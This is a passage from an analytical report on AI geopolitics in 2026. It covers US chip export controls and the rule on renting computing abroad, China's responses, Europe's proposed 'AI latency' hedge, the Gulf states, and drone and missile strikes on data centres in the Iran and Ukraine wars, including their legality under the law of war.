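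The other explanation is commercial. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called China's AI market, which he valued at $50 billion, "effectively closed" to American industry. He argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology and that bans push it to build its own, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January that the sales would help China's chip industry. Both men have a financial interest, since Nvidia would sell the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them.

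The earlier rule for when a response is worthwhile can be used to estimate how serious the threat must be to justify a ban. Suppose the ban costs $50 billion a year and prevents a quarter of the harm that Chinese military AI would do. If officials put the chance of that harm at 50%, the ban is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $400 billion a year. If they put it at 10%, the harm would have to exceed $2 trillion a year. The real cost is lower, because the $50 billion is revenue rather than profit and Nvidia can sell scarce chips to other customers. Even so, officials could reasonably support or oppose a ban depending on how likely they think the threat is.

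Few of the chips had reached China by July, when Kessler called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without saying why, that it had stopped shipping them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Financial Express relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000, so the 600,000 may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold. If the 600,000 figure is right, a single cluster of those chips could train the example model from scratch in about 24 days. A cluster of about 10,000, the number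 that several big Chinese internet companies each obtained, would take about four years.

### The rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that these rentals would need a licence. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The bureau also claimed that its 2023 rule had always forbidden such rentals, which surprised many of the companies.

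A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or a few other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates it at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips.

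Under the earlier assumptions, 760 H100s would need about 52 years to train the example model, but only 19 days for a light adaptation using 0.1% as much computing. The military chatbot ChatBIT needed only a few hours on one chip. The limit makes it hard for Chinese companies to train or run large models abroad, but does little to stop an army laboratory from adapting a small one. It makes more sense as a response to Chinese AI capacity in general than to particular military projects.

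The rule exempts certain recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what people see (NDTV Profit, *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*). Officials evidently think that some computing is recognisably civilian. For most other work above the threshold, the licence requirement depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A supplier must also treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). In effect, the bureau has ordered private companies to carry out customer audits that no agreement between governments provides for.

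The rule's timing had causes besides a new view of the threat. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang says the relationship did not compromise national security, and Beijing rejects the suspicion. Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden administration, attributed the new rule to the scandal, according to Voice of America. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, following lobbying by Trump (WXXI News, 2026, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*). When Huang testified to a Senate committee on 3 December, its Republican chairman said that "our national security was jeopardized", and its senior Democrat accused him of putting profits first (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony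 Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Export controls change with summits, scandals and lobbying, so the rules at any moment are poor evidence of how large a threat officials see. The part that has not changed under two presidents is better evidence. Both presidents kept the newest chips from Chinese buyers without requiring proof that a particular buyer served the army.

### How Beijing reads the controls

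Chinese officials publicly treat the military reasons for export controls as an excuse. He Yongqian of the Commerce Ministry said in June 2026 that Washington was abusing the controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In November the ministry said that the United States had "generalized the concept of national security" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. Xi Jinping had gone further in March 2023, saying that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

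If Xi meant it, he sees the controls as hostile, and any account of threat that includes perceived intentions predicts that he will also see other American programmes as more threatening. But these statements all concern what Washington denies China or does to it, and none describes American companies' data centres as a military danger. China's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November promised more cooperation on AI. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the meeting friendly but thought it would not change America's choice to compete strategically (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

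Beijing's public silence about the American buildout is hard to interpret. Beijing may not be worried, or it may be worried but unwilling to admit that it is behind. It may also want to avoid endorsing the idea that commercial AI is a security threat, since Washington uses that idea to justify export controls.

There appears to be no direct public test of whether a foreign government's intentions affect how threatening Chinese officials find a foreign AI programme. A good test would describe such a programme to Chinese officials and randomly vary whether a company or the army owns it, how large it is, and whether the foreign government has promised peaceful use. If the promise made no difference to how threatening they found the programme, that would support the claim that intentions don't matter. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who felt threatened, a researcher would need almost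 400 people in each group, and few foreign researchers could reach that many Chinese officials. Without such a test, claims about what Beijing fears rest on speeches, articles and behaviour.

China's behaviour shows at least that it is willing to bargain with its mineral exports. In December 2024, after Biden widened the chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025, it also restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in response to Trump's tariffs, and the pressure helped make Washington back down. China suspended the minerals ban for a year as part of a truce in November 2025, and has since extended the suspension to 27 January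 2027.

The same December 2024 notice also banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users. China has kept that ban in force throughout the truce, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think-tank, says the same in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China seems to use the general ban for bargaining and the military one for security, though a government can also keep a ban because doing so has few drawbacks. Washington has bargained with its controls too. As part of the 2025 truce, it suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

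China has also limited its purchases of American chips. In August 2026 it began letting H200s in under case-by-case import licences. The United States had approved up to about 100,000 chips each for big buyers such as ByteDance and Tencent, but they had to keep most of that allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If buying American chips creates dependence, as Huang argues, Chinese officials have a good reason to buy Chinese ones.

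### Europe's proposal for AI latency

By restricting imports, China accepts worse chips now to suffer less if Washington cuts off the supply later. Other governments, including some of America's allies, worry about the same danger. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026), Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute and Keegan McBride of Oxford propose that Europe respond by seeking "AI latency". Europe would not build a frontier model, but it would be able to produce a "good enough" one quickly in a crisis. Ward-Jackson and McBride take the idea from nuclear strategy and name Japan as the clearest example.

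They think Europe's present debate offers two bad choices. One is EuroStack, a plan for a fully European set of digital technologies, which by one estimate would cost $300 billion and take a decade. The other is to adopt foreign AI as fast as possible, which makes economic sense but leaves Europe with nothing to fall back on. They would rather have willing countries begin without waiting for all of Europe to agree. Each would need some national capability to contribute, such as the company Mistral in France. The plan has five elements:

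- A permanent public programme would adapt published models and distil them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
- Members would share data sets and enough computing on their own territory for serious training.
- They would build up a pool of people who know every stage of making a model.
- Governments would buy some open-source AI and practise switching from one supplier to another.
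- Members would agree in advance on what would trigger a full-scale effort.

Possible triggers include sudden export restrictions, diverging regulations, and the loss of online access to a model that important industries rely on. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. A trigger would be harder to define than it is for NATO. An invasion is usually obvious, but members could argue for months about whether there was a crisis if an American developer released a model in Europe six months late, or kept its strongest version for selected customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with hacking tools. That delay would be a problem because the plan depends on speed.

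The value of the hedge depends on how soon Europe could replace what it lost and how good the replacement was. Suppose that a cut-off costs one unit a day until the substitute arrives after $T$ days, and that the substitute then leaves a fraction $g$ of the daily loss in place. Over a year,

$$\text{loss} = T + g\,(365 - T).$$

Preparation might cut $T$ from 300 days to 30. If the substitute recovers 80% of the value ($g = 0.2$), the loss then falls from 313 units to 97. If it recovers only half, the loss falls from about 333 to 198. These numbers are invented, but they show that speed matters less when the substitute is poor.

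The earlier estimates of conversion support the emphasis on published models. A European centre could adapt one in weeks, whereas training a frontier model could take years. Nobody can take back weights that Europe has already downloaded. Singapore's SEA-LION, which Ward-Jackson and McBride give as an example of a successful programme, was built on the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen.

"AI latency" would protect Europe better against losing access to a model than against losing access to computing, unless the shared computing centres were large and under European control. Europe hosts little of the world's AI compute, and American companies run part of that. If the US government ordered Microsoft and Amazon to stop serving European customers, Europe might have a good enough model but too few chips to run it on.

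### Sovereign models and the Gulf

Several states have gone further than latency and trained their own models. Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion words or word fragments. By the arithmetic used for ChatBIT, its training took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a little over 1% of the total for the example frontier model. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 and asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the leading models, a much harder target. Such programmes keep skills at home and serve local languages. Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe cannot afford to try to match the frontier from scratch, and the same is probably true of most countries outside the United States and China.

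The Gulf states have mostly chosen access to American AI technology over independence. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, which had agreed to remove equipment from China's Huawei. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. That November Washington approved the sale of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and to Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. The Gulf has committed less fully to American models than to American chips. K2 Think, which G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, builds on Qwen, a Chinese model.

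This arrangement gives the Emirates far more computing power than a latency programme could, but the US government controls the supply. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for country groups that include the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

| | Loss it guards against | Still needed from abroad | Foreign objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI latency (proposed for Europe)** | American models | Published weights, American chips | None known |
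| **Sovereign models** | Foreign models | American chips | None known |
| **Gulf alignment** | Falling behind in AI | American chips and licences | American, to Chinese equipment |
| **China's own chips** | American chips | Chipmaking machines | American controls since 2022 |

### Does a hedge against a cut-off look like a hedge towards a weapon?

A nuclear hedge shortens the time a state needs to get a weapon that it does not have, that treaties forbid most states to have, and that would change what it could do to its neighbours, whereas Europe's proposed "AI latency" would shorten the time needed to recover something Europe uses openly every day. Activating this hedge would leave Europe with a model somewhat worse than the one it had just lost, so a rival such as Russia would have little new to fear. In the bargaining model of preventive attack, the shift in power $D$ would be close to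 zero.

Ward-Jackson and McBride say that latency would bring deterrence as well as resilience. Nuclear latency can deter an attack because the target might respond by building a bomb, whereas AI latency would deter a supplier from cutting off access because doing so would achieve less than the supplier hoped. The supplier is mainly the United States, an ally, so the proposal is closer to Volpe's cases of countries bargaining with Washington than to Japan facing China. American officials who want foreigners to depend on American technology might dislike it for that reason.

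The physical assets are still much like those of a military programme. People who can adapt a published model for a tax office in two weeks could adapt it for an army, and Ward-Jackson and McBride themselves call AI fundamental to future military capability. No rival is known to have protested against the proposal or the Swiss and Singaporean programmes. But the proposal is only months old and the programmes are small, so rivals may just have had nothing large enough to notice. The US complaint about G42 concerned Chinese access to American technology, not what the Emirates might do with it.

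China's chip industry is the one hedge against a cut-off that has drawn a strong reaction. Beijing can fairly present it as insurance, since Washington has repeatedly shown that it will stop deliveries. In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the ability to make such chips within China would itself be "contrary to U.S. national security", because they could go into missiles and nuclear weapons. China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the 2022 controls, which made the effort more urgent. Each government can then cite the other's response as proof of its suspicions, much as Lupovici describes.

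The American reaction is due partly to the size of China's effort, since a domestic supply of advanced chips would matter far more than a Swiss language model, and partly to relations between the two countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. The United States depends on both and has not tried to stop either.

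## Attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026

Export controls are meant to stop a rival's computing from growing. In 2026 the belligerents in two wars went further and bombed data centres. Physical attacks on large commercial data centres were new, though armed forces had long hacked and jammed each other's computers.

### The Gulf, March to July

The strikes on data centres began on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*. The attack also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain, though it is unclear whether Iran meant to. AWS reported direct hits on the two Emirati sites and a drone strike close to the Bahraini one.

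The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which carries out most of Iran's missile and drone attacks, also published its targets. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, describes a list of 29 technology sites in the region, including some owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. CNN dates the list only to the war's early days. In March the IRGC also declared that organisations in the region linked to 18 American technology companies, including Cisco, Intel and Oracle, were legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). The two lists may come from the same announcement.

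Iran's enemies bombed data centres too. On 5 April an American-Israeli strike hit the one at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Iran's Fars news agency said the centre supported the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services, according to News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). CNN's count of at least five data centres attacked by early August also includes one belonging to a bank in Tehran, according to 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化：数据中心成为重点打击目标* (2026), which does not date the strike.

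Also in April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first phase of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, in a video with a map of the site. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran has attacked the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, but there are no reports that it has hit the campus.

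Reports disagree about when Iran first damaged the Bahraini site. CNN gives 30 April, but an AWS status update that Reuters saw on 15 September puts the first damage in March and the loss of a second group of data centres in April (The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). AWS is the better source on its own buildings, so CNN's date probably refers to the April disruption.

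A ceasefire agreed in June soon collapsed, and the United States resumed its strikes on 8 July. On 19 July it bombed a nuclear power station that Iran was building at Darkhovin, according to Mail.ru's *КСИР атаковал дата-центр Amazon в Бахрейне в ответ на удар США*. Two days later the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody had verified the claim when NDTV Profit's *Iran Targets Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain, Attacks US Military Base* appeared, but satellite images later showed extensive damage. On 24 July the IRGC claimed that another strike on an Amazon data centre had destroyed the remaining buildings, but it did not say where, according to Yicai's *伊朗称袭击美国亚马逊公司一数据中心* (2026).

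### What Amazon's customers lost

A cloud company divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. If three zones each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, at least two would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. An air campaign can have the same reason to hit several zones, so their failures would not be independent. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

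The drones damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The outages disrupted bank payments and ride-hailing. AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move to other regions after the first zone failed, and most moved before the whole region became unavailable in April.

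In September AWS gave up on recovering what the others had left there, along with anything that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. It promised an update on restoring services in the Emirates in the coming months, and one on Bahrain in early 2027. Amazon will therefore need at least most of a year to replace the damaged sites, which is roughly consistent with the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for building a major data centre in the Emirates.

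### Russia and Ukraine

Russia attacked several Ukrainian data centres in September. On the 23rd it destroyed one in Kyiv that belonged to the hosting company MiroHost. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* (2026) reports that the loss affected only about one customer in 20 because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Late that month Russia struck data centres of the telephone company Vodafone and another operator, and in early October it struck one linked to a bank. On 2 December its drones hit a site in Dnipro.

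Russia's defence ministry gave a military reason for each of these attacks except the one on MiroHost, for which no reason has been reported. It said the Dnipro site helped Ukraine's forces process intelligence and satellite images and the bank's site stored intelligence data, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). These claims have not been independently confirmed.

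Ukraine retaliated in the second week of October, when its drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, which provides much of Russia's internet search, mapping and cloud computing. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around cities. In the following days Ukraine struck a data centre that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building. During October Ukrainian attacks affected sites in six Russian regions, including some linked to the tax service, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026).

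Yandex said it could not recover 2.84% of its customers' data, and blamed this partly on customers who had made no backups (Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*). It has since turned backups on by default. Its three supercomputers, which use Nvidia's A100 chips, were in the data centres that Ukraine hit. The United States banned sales of these chips to Russia in 2022, so any that Ukraine destroyed will be hard to replace.

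A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia trails the United States and China in AI by as much as three to five years. Russia's largest data centre, at Kaluga, has a capacity of 63 megawatts (Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*), less than a third of what Abilene was using in December 2025.

### Did the Amazon sites serve American intelligence?

The IRGC gave two reasons for its July strike on Bahrain. Its announcement called the attack a response to the bombing of Darkhovin, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*. Iran also said on Telegram that Amazon provided cloud computing for American military intelligence, and three days later the IRGC repeated that the data centre gave the US military "intelligence support".

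This is true of Amazon as a company, which shares the Pentagon's cloud contract and has a separate top-secret cloud. There is no public evidence that it was true of these buildings, and Amazon declined to comment to CNN. Pentagon contract rules generally require cloud companies to keep the department's data in the United States unless it is on military property or an official has approved another location in writing. An ordinary commercial region in Bahrain is therefore less likely to have held American intelligence, though it is still possible. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, and contractors or local forces that work with it might have used Amazon's services.

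Neither Iran's statement nor the Russian defence ministry's claims should change anyone's estimate much, because a government that bombs a commercial building will claim a military reason whether or not it has one. The law of war gives both governments an incentive to do so.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The usual legal test for whether an object may be attacked is Article 52 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. Iran and the United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, but most lawyers think the definition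 binds every state as customary law.

Whether a shared cloud site meets the first condition usually depends on how it is used. A building that processes targeting data contributes to military action even if most of its customers are shops. The Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations, treats infrastructure with both civilian and military users as a military objective. On this reading, a single military customer can put all of a site's other customers at risk.

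The test still applies to each building separately, so a Pentagon contract does not make everything Amazon owns a target. Andrew Reddie, a professor at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it", but the law requires more than an American connection. An attacker has to do everything feasible to check what the building is used for, and if doubt remains about a normally civilian building, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

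"Purpose" matters most for latent capability. Lawyers generally take it to mean the enemy's intended future use of an object. The possibility of conversion is not enough, since an army could convert almost any large building. An attack on a data centre that does no military work is therefore lawful only if there is evidence of what the enemy intends to do with it, whereas Mearsheimer thinks prudent states should plan around what a rival could do.

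Backups make the second condition harder to meet. If the armed forces' work moves to another region within minutes, destroying one site brings little advantage. The July strikes on Bahrain are especially hard to justify under this test, because the AWS region there had been unavailable to customers since April. Iran might argue that some military systems were still running or that it wanted to prevent repairs, but it has published no evidence of either.

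An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Few people work in a data centre, so the harm is mostly lost services and data, which are difficult to measure. If an outage is likely to kill hospital patients, those deaths clearly count. It is less clear whether lost records count, because the majority view in the Tallinn Manual is that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for stronger protection of civilian data.

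Retaliation does not make a site a military objective, and Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were therefore lawful only if the sites were themselves military objectives. Economic importance is usually not enough either. The United States takes a broader view than most states and claims the right to attack economic assets that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports. Iran's best legal case for striking commercial AI sites would rest on the American interpretation.

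### War aims and AI potential

The attackers may have had several aims at once.

| Possible aim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Damaging military computing** | Amazon's Pentagon contracts, and the reasons Iran and Russia gave | No public proof for any site, and Bahrain was already out of service by July |
| **Economic harm** | Iran also attacked refineries and tourist sites | Iran's published reasons in July were military or retaliatory |
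| **Retaliation** | Timing of the July strike on Bahrain and the October strikes on Yandex | Iran had listed its targets months before July |
| **Slowing a rival's AI** | Strikes on Sharif University and on Yandex's supercomputers, threat to Stargate UAE | Iran has not hit Stargate UAE, and Russia is far behind the frontier |

Iran's recent threats support the economic explanation. At the end of November Mohsen Rezaei, its security chief, said that if Washington resumed its attacks, Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by striking the data centres that American companies are building in the region (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He did not name any sites, and experts CNN interviewed doubted that such attacks could cause a crisis that large, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026).

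The doubt is well founded. Stargate UAE will cost $30 billion, about what America's biggest technology companies spend on computing clusters in 16 days at the 2026 rate. Destroying it might reduce stock market value by much more than that, but Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that the American AI industry does not depend on the Gulf. The loss would probably hurt the Gulf states more than America.

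Rezaei threatened data centres that are unfinished and so have no military use yet. He offered to leave them alone if the United States did not attack, which makes them closer to hostages than to targets of the preventive sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A government that feared what the data centres would do once they were running would want to destroy them whatever Washington did.

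Iran's behaviour before the war is better evidence of how it responds to potential military use alone. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019, and Amazon has shared the Pentagon's cloud contract since 2022. Iran had missiles and drones that could reach the site throughout, but it didn't attack, even during the war of June 2025, until the United States and Israel started a much larger war. The American military's use of AI had also grown by then and may have contributed to the change, but the war is the simpler explanation.

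In the model of preventive attack, the cost $k$ of striking an American company's building is high in peacetime because the strike could start a war. By 1 March Iran was already at war, so attacking one more target added little to that cost. A belligerent might therefore attack a data centre that has only a small chance of being useful to its enemy. Mueller had predicted that such attacks would come during a war that started over something else.

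Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, treat such attacks as part of a longer contest over AI. In their model, each country builds up its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workforce, and an adversary can try to reduce any of them. They compare data centres to military airfields, which an enemy can find and bomb. They began the work in January 2026, when many of these risks were still hypothetical. The model shows how such a contest could work. It is not evidence that one is under way, because it has no numbers and assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power.

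Bombing and export controls can together do damage that neither could do alone, because the owner cannot replace the destroyed chips. The damage would matter much more to a country near the frontier that relied on foreign chips. The attack on Yandex comes closest to a real example, but the war in Ukraine was in its fifth year and the reported motive was retaliation.

No state is known to have physically attacked another's data centre in peacetime. This is only weak evidence that states have not tried sabotage, since a saboteur would want the failure to look like an accident. It does suggest that governments have not yet been alarmed enough by a rival's commercial AI to bomb its data centres openly.

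### Insurance, siting and defence

Insurance has become more expensive for data centres in exposed places, and some owners may not be able to get it. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks and that some clients were reconsidering whether to build. If a $30 billion site has even a 1% chance each year of losing a tenth of its value to an attack, an insurer has to charge $30 million a year to break even.

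Defending a large site costs far more than attacking it. Stargate UAE's budget is $30 million per megawatt, while most estimates put the price of a Shahed drone between $20,000 and $50,000. At the higher price, an attacker who loses 19 of every 20 drones spends $1 million for each one that gets through. If that drone destroys one megawatt, the damage is 30 times the cost of the attack. An analyst quoted by Stokel-Walker says that screens around generators and cooling equipment, or netting that obstructs aerial surveillance, can help a little. But aviation law usually bars private operators from jamming or shooting down drones without official permission.

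The Emirates are reconsidering their plans for the whole 5-gigawatt campus. Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the design, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some modifications. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, and G42, the company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. The Tehran Times article *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the Reuters report as a defeat for Abu Dhabi, which goes well beyond what the sources said.

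Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, where a Ukrainian strike would involve another country. Yandex has opened a new zone without saying where it is. Russia has little computing to spare, with nearly 90% of its cloud capacity in use, Kommersant estimates. President Vladimir Putin has therefore ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for Russian information services and to hand it over within 24 hours if a government commission asks. The order does not mention the armed forces, but it is the closest thing so far to a law setting Compute Mobilization Latency, the delay that Pruet and colleagues proposed to measure. It also helps Ukraine argue that private Russian computing is at the state's disposal.

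Some of these defences would make the security dilemma worse. Many small sites are harder to inspect or monitor by satellite than one large one, and a company that hides a data centre from drones also hides it from rivals who want to know what it is for. Emirati officials are considering putting their most sensitive computing, including the military's, inside mountains. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and this did not help convince other governments that the plant was civilian.
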